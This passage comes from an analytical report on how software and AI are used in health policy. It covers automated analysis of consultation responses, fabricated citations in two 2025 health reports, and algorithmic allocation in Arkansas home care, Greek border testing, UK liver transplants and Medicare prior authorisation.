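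US agencies must also answer significant comments, because courts have interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 as requiring it. In 1977 a federal appeals court described these as comments that, if true, are relevant to the decision and, if adopted, would require a change to the rule. A single person's comment can be significant regardless of how many others agree with it.

Software can help staff find and summarise significant comments, but staff still have to analyse and answer them. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled against HHS for approving work requirements in Arkansas's Medicaid programme. HHS had acknowledged commenters' warnings that people would lose coverage, then dismissed them without proper analysis. HHS already knew what the commenters had said, so a more accurate summary would not have helped. The Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 2022 because the dispute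 had become moot.

### How theme-finding software works

The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year. Its Incubator for AI, an in-house software team, built a tool called Consult to analyse the free-text answers, a job that can cost up to £100,000 per consultation when outside consultants do it. The work has four steps:

1. The software reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, such as "training standards are too low".
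2. Officials edit the list. They can merge, split, add or delete themes.
3. A language model assigns one or more of the agreed themes to each answer.
4. Reviewers check some or all of the assignments and correct them. A dashboard then shows how often each theme came up.

Officials influence the result most when they edit the list of themes, because the software can only count themes on that list. In a Scottish consultation, officials split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into one for each characteristic, which gave them more useful information. A team could just as easily merge an objection it disliked into a vaguer theme.

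### The evaluations of Consult

The first live test was a Scottish Government consultation, held from December 2024 to February 2025, on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. It received replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations (Scottish Government, *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*). *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how four officials worked on the themes and six reviewers then checked the theme assignments.

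The evaluation uses the F1 score to measure agreement, where 1 means perfect agreement. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of assigned themes that the reviewer considered correct. If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer thinks A, B and C all apply, precision is 100 percent, recall is 67 percent and F1 is 0.8.

Consult's average score was 0.76, and reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60 percent of answers, spending a median of 23 seconds on each answer. Makinson and colleagues conclude that the differences had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which they treat as the main influence on policy. That conclusion is a little too favourable, because in four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. In the question the evaluation uses as its example, the top two themes swapped places, which would have changed what a minister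 heard was the public's main concern. Consult counted 318 answers for one theme and 277 for the other, while reviewers counted 250 and 329.

The developers have since tested Consult on a call for evidence about the water industry and on a consultation about health and disability benefits. For the benefits consultation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. The agreement score between Consult and a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Consult performed about equally well on answers from disabled and non-disabled people.

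These scores don't show that Consult sorts answers better than people do, because the reviewers saw its themes before choosing their own. Suppose Consult sorts 100 answers and two reviewers each change its choice on a different 20. Each reviewer then agrees with Consult on 80 answers, but the reviewers agree with each other on only 60. Consult would look more consistent than the reviewers even if all 40 changes were right. The two scores also come from different phases of the test, and experts gave further feedback on the themes between those phases.

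The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested the department's own tool both with and without reviewers seeing the software's answer first, and suggests how much this matters.

| Test | Did reviewers see the software's themes first? | Software's score against reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, health and disability benefits | Yes | 0.816 |
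| Transport tool, 11 questions | No | 0.75 |
| Transport tool, 7 questions in live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

Some of the gap between 0.75 and 0.93 may come from the questions, which differed between the tests. But part of it is probably because people are reluctant to change an answer that looks reasonable.

Even so, 0.75 without any influence on the reviewers is a respectable score, because people often disagree on this task. In the water exercise, two human teams agreed only 55 percent of the time, according to Think Digital Partners (2025). Software is probably about as good as people at sorting common themes, and it is much cheaper. Consult sorted more than 50,000 water responses in two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. If 22 hours was the experts' combined time and they worked at the Scottish reviewers' typical pace, they looked at about 3,400 answers,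 or 7 percent. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says the team is testing Consult on a few live consultations and plans a wider rollout in 2027.

### How a decisive objection can disappear

An average score gives little information about rare points. Suppose the committee considering lung scans proposes inviting everyone whose medical record lists them as a smoker, and 1,000 people reply with one point each.

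| Point made | Replies | Replies the software sorts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Early diagnosis saves lives | 450 | 450 |
| The clinics are too far away | 300 | 300 |
| The money would do more good elsewhere | 247 | 247 |
| One region lost its smoking records when it changed computer systems | 3 | 0 |

The software files the last three replies under "clinics are too far away", since they also concern people who will not get a scan. Its average score is 0.997, and it ranks the main themes perfectly. But the committee never learns that thousands of smokers in one region will not receive an invitation, the only point in the consultation that shows the plan will not work as written. If staff check 100 replies at random, there is a 73 percent chance they will miss all three.

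The real evaluations show signs of this weakness. In the Scottish test, either Consult or a reviewer could label an answer "Other" if it gave a reason that was not on the list. Reviewers used the label 793 times and Consult 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added it, they were replacing Consult's label "No Reason Given" because they thought the person had given a reason. Some of the 793 were reviewers' mistakes. The reviewers also realised later that Consult had found most of the missing themes and included them in its original long list, but they were lost when the list was shortened.

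In the benefits consultation, reviewers marked 4.5 percent of answers "None of the above", an option Consult did not have. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes the low figure as reassurance that the list covered every common theme. But 4.5 percent of the answers in the main phase is about 3,200, and an unexpected objection is most likely to be among them. One person could read them all in about 53 hours, at a minute each. The evaluation also excluded themes with less than 5 percent of answers from its ranking comparison, so it could not show whether Consult handled rare themes well.

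The transport department's tool has a separate step that looks for "golden insights", rare points that may matter for policy. Reviewers kept about 90 percent of what it found. But they had seen the tool's list and read only a random sample of responses themselves, so they were unlikely to notice a rare point it had missed.

A health ministry could borrow the American definition of a significant comment and have the software flag every reply that, if true, would require a change to the proposal. Officials would then read the flagged replies in full. The software should flag too many rather than too few, because a false alarm takes only a minute to read and a missed objection could lose the ministry a court case. Officials should also read every reply from an organisation, flagged or not, since there were only 132 of these in Scotland.

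Looking for decisive points also gives some protection against people who try to distort the count. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a newspaper report of a University of Edinburgh study of the UK's 2023 consultation on vaping. The health department judged 76 percent of the 118,756 responses fraudulent. Almost all of these came from bots that opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Without them, 79.6 percent of responses supported the plans. The bots mostly answered multiple-choice questions, but a language model can now write 90,000 differently worded versions of one objection. These would push the objection to the top of a ranking of themes, but an official looking for reasons to change the rule would still have only one argument to consider. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026),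 the researcher Chris Schmitz suggests letting each citizen comment only once. That would prevent mass submissions, but people might have to prove who they are, which could deter patients with something private to say.

Summaries can also lose the force of what people said. Canada's government used four language models to analyse 64,600 responses to a consultation on AI policy, and used AI to help summarise 32 papers from its expert advisers. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) argues that the official summary turned blunt criticism into a list of balanced priorities. Geist compared it partly with a summary he had made with ChatGPT, and officials may have softened the criticism themselves, so the case does not prove that language models caused this. He could make the comparison only because the government had published the experts' papers. It did not publish the survey responses, so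 nobody outside could check that part of the summary in the same way.

### Two reports with false sources

Officials can ask a language model to write up their evidence, but FDA employees have seen Elsa, the agency's AI tool, invent studies. In 2025, two published health policy documents were found to cite research that did not exist.

On 22 May 2025 the White House released a report on children's health by the Make America Healthy Again Commission, which Robert F. Kennedy Jr chaired. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of its more than 500 sources did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, named as the first author of a paper on adolescent anxiety, said she had not written it. Other references were real but did not support the text. The commission cited a review as evidence that psychotherapy works better than medication, but a co-author said the review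 had not covered psychotherapy.

The White House blamed formatting problems. HHS replaced the false references and said the substance of the report had not changed. Neither confirmed that anyone had used AI. The Washington Post found that some of the web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to references, which is strong evidence that somebody used ChatGPT or a similar product to find sources. The marker does not show who did so or whether AI wrote any of the text.

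The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid the consulting firm Deloitte almost 1.6 million Canadian dollars for a ten-year health workforce plan and published it in May 2025. In November 2025, The Independent, a local news site, found that the plan contained at least four citations to research that did not appear to exist. Some of these citations supported claims about whether recruitment and retention measures were worth their cost. The plan also named real researchers as authors of papers they had not written. One of them, Martha MacLeod, said her team had never done the cost analysis attributed to it.

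Deloitte said it would correct a small number of citations and stood by its recommendations. Unlike the US government, it confirmed some use of AI, saying that AI had not written the plan but had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations".

HHS and Deloitte both maintained that their conclusions still held without the sources. That may be true if other studies support the same claims, but then the authors should cite those studies. If there are no such studies, the claims are unsupported. If the authors reached a conclusion first and looked for references afterwards, the conclusion was never based on those references. This matters for a workforce plan because a province may spend millions on a bonus scheme it believes is cost-effective.

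### A routine for checking sources

The two cases show that checking whether a source exists is necessary but not sufficient. The review that did not cover psychotherapy would have passed that test. A ministry needs a routine that also compares each source with the claim it supports:

1. Writers cite only documents that someone on the team has opened and saved. If a language model suggests a paper, it is a lead until somebody finds it.
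2. Software looks up each reference in a library database and flags any whose title, authors, journal and year do not match. An ordinary database search is safer here than a language model, which might confirm its own invention.
3. The writer records the page or passage that supports each claim.
4. A colleague who did not write the draft reads that passage and checks the population, the size of the effect and its direction. A study of college students does not establish anything about children under five.
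5. For the few claims that a recommendation depends on, the colleague reads the whole study and, if any doubt remains, writes to its authors.
6. If a reference turns out to be false, the team rechecks all the others and reworks every figure that relied on it. The published correction lists what changed.

Checking 500 references at five minutes each would take one person about 42 hours, roughly a working week. A week's pay is small compared with the cost of the Newfoundland plan. Most of this work is ordinary scholarly practice that predates AI, because human writers misquote studies too. Language models make checking more urgent because they produce false references quickly and in the correct format, so a tidy bibliography is no longer a sign that somebody has read the papers.

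Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, similarly advise policymakers to treat a model's output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources. They add that a named person should answer for the work and that the public should know how officials used the model. With the routine, that person can show the source passage and the checker's name for each important claim.

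### Whose knowledge gets into the document

A policy document can leave out important knowledge even if every reference is accurate. WHO warns of "epistemic injustice", a philosophical term for wronging people as knowers, for example by not taking their testimony seriously. It is concerned that AI favours evidence that is plentiful, numerical and produced by powerful institutions. Lived experience, local expertise and Indigenous knowledge then count for less, and the groups who hold that knowledge lose influence over what policymakers accept as evidence.

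Fourie and colleagues point out that what is absent from a language model's training data is largely absent from its output. For example, a ministry might want to know why pregnant women in a remote northern community seek care late. A model can draw on hundreds of studies about distance, income and education. The local midwives and elders know that women are afraid of being flown south to give birth alone, but nobody has published a study of it. A national consultation may not bring this out either. If only 12 of 12,000 responses come from the community, their answer may not be identified as a theme.

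This problem predates AI. Guideline bodies already gave trials more weight than testimony, often for good reasons, since personal experience can mislead people about whether a treatment works. But the women's fear is compatible with the trial evidence, and it explains why a clinic that works well elsewhere might stand empty in their community. Because a fluent, well-referenced summary looks complete, officials may stop asking what is missing from it.

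Supporters of these tools reply that the old methods excluded people too. Analysts often build their list of themes from a sample of responses, and the Department for Transport's guidance recommends 100 to 200. If 20 people among 50,000 make the same unusual point, a random sample of 200 has only about an 8 percent chance of including any of them. Analysts may add the theme later if they read the remaining responses, but in a large consultation they sometimes analyse only a sample, whereas software processes every response. Some of the Scottish officials also thought Consult reduced bias because it took its themes from the responses rather than their own expectations.

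This reply is partly persuasive. A tool that finds the 20 responses and puts them in front of an official gives the people who wrote them a better hearing than before. If it only adds them to a count of 3,000, no official has read them, and the ministry can still claim to have analysed every response. No tool can find the views of people who did not respond, perhaps because they had no internet connection or did not expect anyone to listen.

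Officials can reach some of those people by talking to them. For *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues held focus groups on the risks of language models in public health, because most earlier lists of risks came from computer scientists. They spoke with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public, including people with experience of opioid addiction or violence from a partner. AI can also help at such meetings. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a product that transcribes group discussions and identifies themes while the participants are still in the room, so that they can correct the output.

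The transport department estimates that its tool saves 50 to 70 percent of the time and cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation. A health ministry with similar savings could use some of that time and money to send someone north to meet the midwives.

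## Letting software apply a health policy to individual cases

After a ministry or an insurer consults on and publishes a policy, somebody has to apply it to individual people. A home-care policy might promise disabled people the help they need, and an official then has to work out how many hours a week that means for a woman who cannot get out of bed. If software calculates the hours, much of the official's discretion passes to the formula's designers, who in effect decided her case months earlier without knowing about her.

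### Who decides once a rule is in code

Suppose a nurse used to visit each applicant and grant between 10 and 50 hours of help a week, and the agency replaces her judgement with a points system. Its designers have to choose:

- Inputs: the form asks whether the applicant can eat unaided, but not whether her daughter works nights.
- Weights: needing help to eat scores four points, and needing help to wash scores two.
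- Thresholds: 20 points puts an applicant in the high-need group.
- Amounts: the high-need group gets 40 hours a week, and the group below it gets 25.

An applicant with 19 points gets 15 hours less than one with 20, even though their answers may differ on only one question. A nurse free to decide might have given the first applicant 38 hours. Under the points system, the nurse asks the questions and adds up the score, but whoever set the threshold has already decided how many hours everyone who scores 19 will get.

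Anyone could apply this system by hand. In machine learning, past data would determine the weights, but people would still choose the data, the outcome to predict and the threshold. Staff keep their discretion only if they may depart from the result, and an agency can forbid that whether the result comes from a paper form or an advanced model.

Agencies have good reasons to want a formula. One nurse might give a woman 30 hours of care where another would give her 45, and she would never know that she got the stricter nurse. If the agency publishes the formula's weights, outsiders can dispute them before anyone loses care, which they cannot do with nurses' private habits. Correcting an error in the formula also corrects it in every later case.

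### Home care in Arkansas

In January 2016, Arkansas began using software to help set people's hours of home care under ARChoices. This Medicaid programme pays carers to help disabled and older people at home with washing, dressing, eating and moving about. According to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), nurses from the state's Department of Human Services had for about 17 years used their professional discretion to set each person's hours, up to 56 a week. Under the new method, a nurse entered the answers to a 286-question assessment, and software placed the person in one of 23 tiers. The department had assigned each tier a number of hours, from 6 to 81 a week.

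Before 2016, a nurse who saw that a client took an hour to eat a meal could allow time for it. Afterwards, she could not move clients to another tier, whatever their needs. She still had some influence through the answers she recorded, since for some people scoring three instead of four on one item meant dozens fewer hours of care a month, but she did not necessarily know which answers mattered. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, recalled that when clients asked about their cuts, nurses told them it was the computer. He also found an assessment that recorded no foot problems for a client because that person was an amputee.

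The nurses' discretion had passed to several groups. InterRAI, an international network of health researchers, designed the sorting method, in which only about 60 of the answers counted. A software company wrote the program, and the department chose the hours for each tier. The method was a flowchart of fixed rules, about 20 pages long when printed. People lost care because of it, even though it used no machine learning.

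The state had reasons for the change. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that CMS, the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. State officials also said the old system was open to favouritism, but recipients replied that there was no evidence of this. By May 2016, the new method had cut hours for 47 percent of recipients and raised them for 43 percent, according to state data cited by the plaintiffs in a later lawsuit. The nurses had therefore probably been giving some people too few hours. All seven plaintiffs, who were among the most severely disabled recipients, lost hours.

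| Plaintiff's main conditions | Weekly hours set by a nurse | Weekly hours under the algorithm | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis | 40 | 19 | 53% |
| Heart failure, kidney disease and lung disease | 48 | 21 | 56% |
| Partial paralysis after a broken neck | 56 | about 32 | 43% |
| Severe spinal conditions | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Quadriplegia | 56 | 37 | 34% |
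| Leg amputation and nerve damage | 42 | 33 | 21% |

Louella Jones, whose hours fell from 40 to 19, testified that she went without food because she could not prepare it, and that she had to stay in soiled clothing until her skin became irritated. She could not pay for more help and had no family or friends nearby.

Hardly anyone had expected the cuts. In its notice of the new rule, the department said it was merging two programmes and raising a pay rate from $4.19 to $4.50 per quarter-hour. In December 2015, recipients got a letter saying that the programme was getting a new name and that they would "continue to receive the same services".

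### What the Arkansas courts decided

The first case to reach trial involved Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. The algorithm had cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016) reports that Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithms, examined her case during the trial and found that the software had put her in a less severe category than it should have.

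The lawsuit also revealed that the software company had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the care hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup (2020). The company admitted the cerebral palsy mistake but defended its handling of diabetes because New York used the same version of the algorithm. Fries agreed that this was a marginal choice rather than an error, but he calculated that it had counted against about 19 percent of recipients. The state had not noticed that the company had made this choice.

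In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on her claim of inadequate notice but against her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards, meaning criteria that people could find out and apply. The judge did not reject the algorithm, but the state had to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for cutting them.

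The seven other recipients sued in the state courts, which also concentrated on procedure. In February 2017 a trial judge stopped the department from cutting their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order that November. It agreed that the harm was irreparable, because money paid later could not make up for missed meals and treatment. It also agreed that the plaintiffs were likely to win, because the trial judge had found that the notice did not explain the nature and significance of the new method. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, the plaintiffs did not have to go through the department's own appeals first. The trial judge had thought such appeals would be futile.

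In May 2018, the trial judge barred the method statewide until the department adopted it properly. The department responded with an emergency rule containing the same method. The judge held the department in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed him because the law allowed emergency rules, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). By the time the Arkansas Supreme Court decided *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the department had issued a new rule and the judge had lifted his ban. State legislators approved rules for the algorithm even though a subcommittee chairman told disabled recipients that it was "not the system we want", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

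Arkansas could not give the decision back to the nurses without federal approval. During the litigation, a CMS official told the state that it could not use nurse discretion to allocate hours and that CMS would not approve a "subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

Arkansas later replaced the algorithm with a simpler one. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, the new system classified 30 percent of recipients as ineligible for any care, and many lost it before they could appeal. The group helped fight the earlier system, so it is hardly neutral, but its account suggests that a simpler formula is not necessarily better for recipients.

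None of these rulings settled whether the tiers gave people the right amount of care. Fries defended the algorithm because he thought a formula could distribute limited care more rationally than nurses could. But he also said he had advised states to introduce such systems gradually and let people adjust the results, and that Arkansas, which took away staff's ability to override the algorithm, had ignored him.

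### Choosing which travellers to test in Greece

Software can be a better choice when staff know almost nothing about the people in front of them. In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists without enough tests or testing staff for everyone who arrived. Border guards could not tell by looking whether a healthy-seeming traveller carried COVID-19. From 6 August to 30 October, a system called Eva chose whom to test.

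Eva used reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a system adjusts its choices according to the results of earlier ones. The process worked as a loop:

1. Travellers gave their country, region, age and gender.
2. Eva used recent test results to estimate how common infection was among similar travellers.
3. It selected travellers from groups with high estimated rates, and also some from groups about which it had little data.
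4. The results updated the estimates for later arrivals.

Tests on little-known groups help correct the system's risk estimates, even though they look wasteful. If Eva had tested only the groups already rated as risky, an outbreak elsewhere could have grown without producing a single positive test at the border.

Greece tested about 17 percent of an estimated 41,830 households a day, or roughly 7,100, according to Medical Xpress (2021). Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) reports that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected people without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on epidemiological measures, such as a country's reported case rate. For every 100 infected travellers that random testing would have found, those policies would have found 128 to 148, and Eva found 185. The comparison with those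 policies is fairer, because a government without Eva would probably have used case rates rather than random testing.

These results come from the system's own designers, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. The numbers for the alternatives are estimates of what would have happened. But each choice led to a test result, so the designers could constantly check Eva's predictions. Arkansas had no comparable measure of whether 32 hours of care was enough.

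Officials kept control of the border rules. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta say in *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System* that they built Eva with the Greek government to find infected travellers and also to estimate how common the virus was among arrivals. According to INFORMS's *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions*, these estimates informed national travel protocols. If infections rose among arrivals from one country, for example, the government could grey-list that country, requiring a negative test before travel. Nature Asia reports that the designers estimate earlier grey-listing in the peak season stopped 6.7 percent more infected travellers from entering. Officials could weigh that benefit against lost tourism, which Eva was not programmed to take into account.

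Eva's task was also much easier to justify than cutting home care, because a healthy traveller it selected needlessly only had to take a swab test and wait. Singling people out by country, age and gender would be far harder to defend if they lost a carer as a result.

### Offering livers in the United Kingdom

A liver from a deceased donor can go to only one adult unless surgeons split it, so choosing one patient leaves others waiting. Until 2018, UK transplant centres allocated most livers among their own patients. Since then, a national formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked patients across the country for many livers. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info.

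The score estimates how long a patient would live with the transplant and without it, and subtracts one from the other. It counts only the next five years, probably because longer predictions are less reliable. With invented figures, the effect is easy to see:

| | Woman aged 30 | Man aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years without a transplant, out of the next five | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected years with a transplant, out of the next five | 4.5 | 4.0 |
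| Benefit over five years | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 25 | 12 |

The man gets the liver under the five-year limit, but the woman would get it if the formula counted a whole lifetime. A screening committee faces the same choice between preventing deaths and gaining years of life, but here the choice is implicit in the five-year limit.

At first, the scheme did what its designers wanted. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that in the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplants did not worsen. Researchers later found that more livers were going to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and that death rates had become similar across ages. Someone who thinks each patient should have the same chance of surviving the wait might call that a success.

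TechInformed, citing a BBC report, says younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average for a liver transplant than patients over 60. They had also waited longer before 2018, but the gap had since widened. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. If he is right, the formula works almost like an age limit, and a committee that had written such a limit would have had to defend it in public.

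In their newsletter, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that patient groups had warned about the bias and that a 2024 study in The Lancet confirmed it. They also argue that people can understand how such a system behaves without understanding its internal workings, since a patient mostly wants to know what it does in her own case. For example, doctors could enter the same patient's details with an age of 30 and then 60, and compare the scores. In another Lancet paper, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), doctors and researchers reported that the score had produced results that made little sense, and called for greater transparency.

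The people who run the scheme say they continue to monitor it and investigate signs that it disadvantages some patients. National records of who waited, who received a liver and who died made both the fall in deaths and the disadvantage to the young clearer. Monitoring can show that a larger share of livers now goes to older patients, but somebody still has to decide whether five years is the right limit. Doctors, patients and the public could debate that without reading the code.

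### Prior authorisation in Medicare

Prior authorisation means an insurer must approve a treatment before the patient has it. Private insurers in the United States use it widely, but traditional Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, used to require it for few services. In January 2026, CMS began testing a model called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025), the test covers six states and runs until the end of 2031.

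CMS hires technology companies that use AI and other software to review requests for selected services. Doctors and suppliers can choose whether to ask for approval in advance.

If they do not, a company reviews the claim after the treatment but before Medicare pays. CMS has said that licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision to refuse a request.

The companies earn more when Medicare spends less. For each denied claim, CMS pays the company a share of the amount it would otherwise have spent, adjusted for accuracy and timeliness. Suppose that share is $1,000 per denial and a company correctly denies 16 of 100 claims, earning $16,000. If it also denied five claims that Medicare should have paid, it would earn $21,000. The accuracy adjustment would have to cut its payment by about 24 percent to cancel the gain, and CMS can only make that cut if it detects the wrongful denials.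 The clinicians who confirm denials work for the same companies.

Medicare has tried something similar. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS once paid auditors contingency fees, which led to denials and a large backlog of appeals.

Few results are available so far. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites Washington Post figures for Texas, where about 62 percent of requests were approved at first and 84 percent after physicians reviewed the refusals. Of every 100 requests, then, 38 were initially refused and physicians approved 22 of those. Because physicians changed more than half of the initial refusals, the figures are better evidence of human judgement than a written rule alone. They may also mean that the first stage refuses too many reasonable requests, and those 22 patients had to wait for the second review. The figures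 cannot show whether the remaining 16 refusals were right. Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90 percent of requests, although they cover different services.

Hospitals in Washington state say that patients are waiting longer, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* (from Senator Cantwell's office), which uses hospital association data from 16 hospitals. Both the senator and the hospitals oppose the prior authorization model, so independent figures would be more persuasive. A June letter published by Representative DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for such figures, including waiting times, refusals and appeals in each state.

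CMS could learn a lot from WISeR, because the other 44 states provide a comparison. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* has already analysed spending on the selected services in the six states from 2019 to 2025, which gives a baseline. But spending would fall whether the companies had stopped useless operations or useful ones. To find out which, CMS would have to follow the patients who were refused, or ask independent clinicians to review a sample of refusals without knowing the original decision. It may not get the chance, because the model faces a lawsuit and possible repeal by Congress.

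### What separates the four cases

| | Arkansas home care | Eva | Liver score | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured outcomes | Hours granted, but not whether they were enough | A test result for each traveller selected | Deaths while waiting and survival afterwards | Early approval rates from one state |
| Comparison | Hours under the nurses | Estimated results of other testing policies | The earlier way of offering livers | Other states, in principle |
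| Human override | Nurses could not change a tier | Officials set the border rules | Surgeons can decline a liver for a patient | Physicians reversed many first-stage refusals in Texas |
| Appeal | Available, but rarely successful | Hardly needed | Too late once someone else has the liver | Only after treatment |
| Who can correct the formula | The department and its supplier, who acted after a lawsuit | The designers, using each new set of results | The national transplant service | CMS and the companies it pays |

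The type of software explains little of this. Eva was the most sophisticated of the systems whose designers published a method, and it has the best evidence behind it. Arkansas used a flowchart and caused the most obvious harm. Eva's designers learned from new test results throughout the season, while Arkansas discovered its coding mistakes when a lawyer questioned the algorithm's inventor in court.

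An agency also needs both a way for staff to override the software and a formula that can be corrected. A nurse with the power to add hours could have helped Ethel Jacobs that week, but she might never have realised that the software was mishandling cerebral palsy everywhere. An engineer could have fixed the code for everyone, but would not have known that a particular client lived alone. The agency needs staff to record why they overrode the software so that the engineer can look for a pattern.

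### Appeals that can change the result

For people who lose care, an appeal may be the only way to reach someone with discretion. Appeals seldom helped in Arkansas, where people could not point to a mistake in software that nobody had explained to them. De Liban said that of 196 people who had appealed at one point before the federal ruling, only nine won, mostly Legal Aid clients who succeeded on procedural grounds.

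Idaho had a similar problem with a formula that set budgets for disabled people's care. The state at first called the formula a trade secret. Applicants could appeal to a human official, but Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, which sued, said these officials considered it beyond their authority and expertise to question the formula's result.

In Michigan, a woman named Noon who had been too ill to work for eight years lost her private insurance, applied for Medicaid and was refused. An attorney who helped her win an appeal blamed an IT error, according to KFF Health News' *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. An applicant without a lawyer might have believed the refusal was correct.

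WISeR's appeals have a different weakness. According to the National Law Review, a doctor whose request fails can resubmit it with a detailed rationale, but can appeal formally only after performing the service and being refused payment. If the doctor won't risk performing an expensive operation unpaid, the patient has no operation and no denied claim to appeal. A low appeal rate would therefore be weak evidence that the refusals were correct.

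Some countries' data-protection and AI laws give people rights to an explanation or a human review, but an agency can set up a useful appeal process without waiting for such laws. The decision letter should list the answers that changed the result. After the federal ruling, Arkansas began showing recipients which items had changed since their last assessment, so that someone could at least reply that she still needed help to eat. The person hearing the appeal needs the power to grant a different number of hours. Existing care should continue until the appeal is decided, because winning later does not make up for meals a client missed while waiting.

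The agency should also look for everyone else with the same problem. When Arkansas officials learned of the cerebral palsy mistake, some suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge their cuts. Those people could not have known that the software was wrong, because the department had not known either. Another official eventually wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

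## How human review turns into routine approval

Under WISeR, Medicare's test of prior authorisation, physicians in Texas reversed more than half of the refusals from the first stage of review. If the first stage improved, the physicians would find less to reverse, and after a few months of agreeing with it some might stop opening the files. The refusal letters would look the same, and nobody could detect the change from the share of refusals they confirmed. A physician who confirms 98 out of 100 may have read every file and found two mistakes, or may have read only the two that looked odd.

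### How many errors a reviewer has to catch

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations about home care and 50 are wrong. Reviewers catch some of these errors, but they also wrongly overturn 2 percent of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds 19 errors. If they catch 60 percent of the tool's errors, 20 remain, for a total of 39 wrong outcomes. If they catch only 20 percent, 40 remain and the total is 59, more than the 50 the agency would have had without review. Review reduces the number of wrong outcomes only if reviewers catch more than 19 of the tool's 50 errors, or 38 percent.

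The break-even rate depends heavily on the tool's error rate, *e*. If reviewers wrongly overturn a share *f* of the tool's correct recommendations, the break-even rate is *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*. The table keeps *f* at 2 percent.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Right ones that reviewers overturn | Share of errors they must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 20 | 19.6 | 98% |
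| 10 | 19.8 | More than all of them |

The same reviewers who improve decisions made with a mediocre tool can therefore make decisions worse when the tool is good. When the tool makes only 10 errors, they need to overturn far fewer recommendations, so it is hard to tell whether a reviewer who rarely overturns them has become properly cautious or has stopped reading them.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. A missed error might leave a woman without meals, while a wrongful overturn might give someone three more hours of help than they need. If each missed error does five times as much harm as a wrongful overturn, the tool alone causes 250 units of harm. The reviewers who catch 20 percent of errors reduce that to 219, so even weak review is worth having in that case.

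The number of overrides doesn't show whether review is improving an agency's decisions. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of errors overturn 49 recommendations and those who catch 20 percent overturn 29, so both groups look conscientious. Yet approving every recommendation would leave 50 wrong outcomes, fewer than the second group leaves.

### Automation bias

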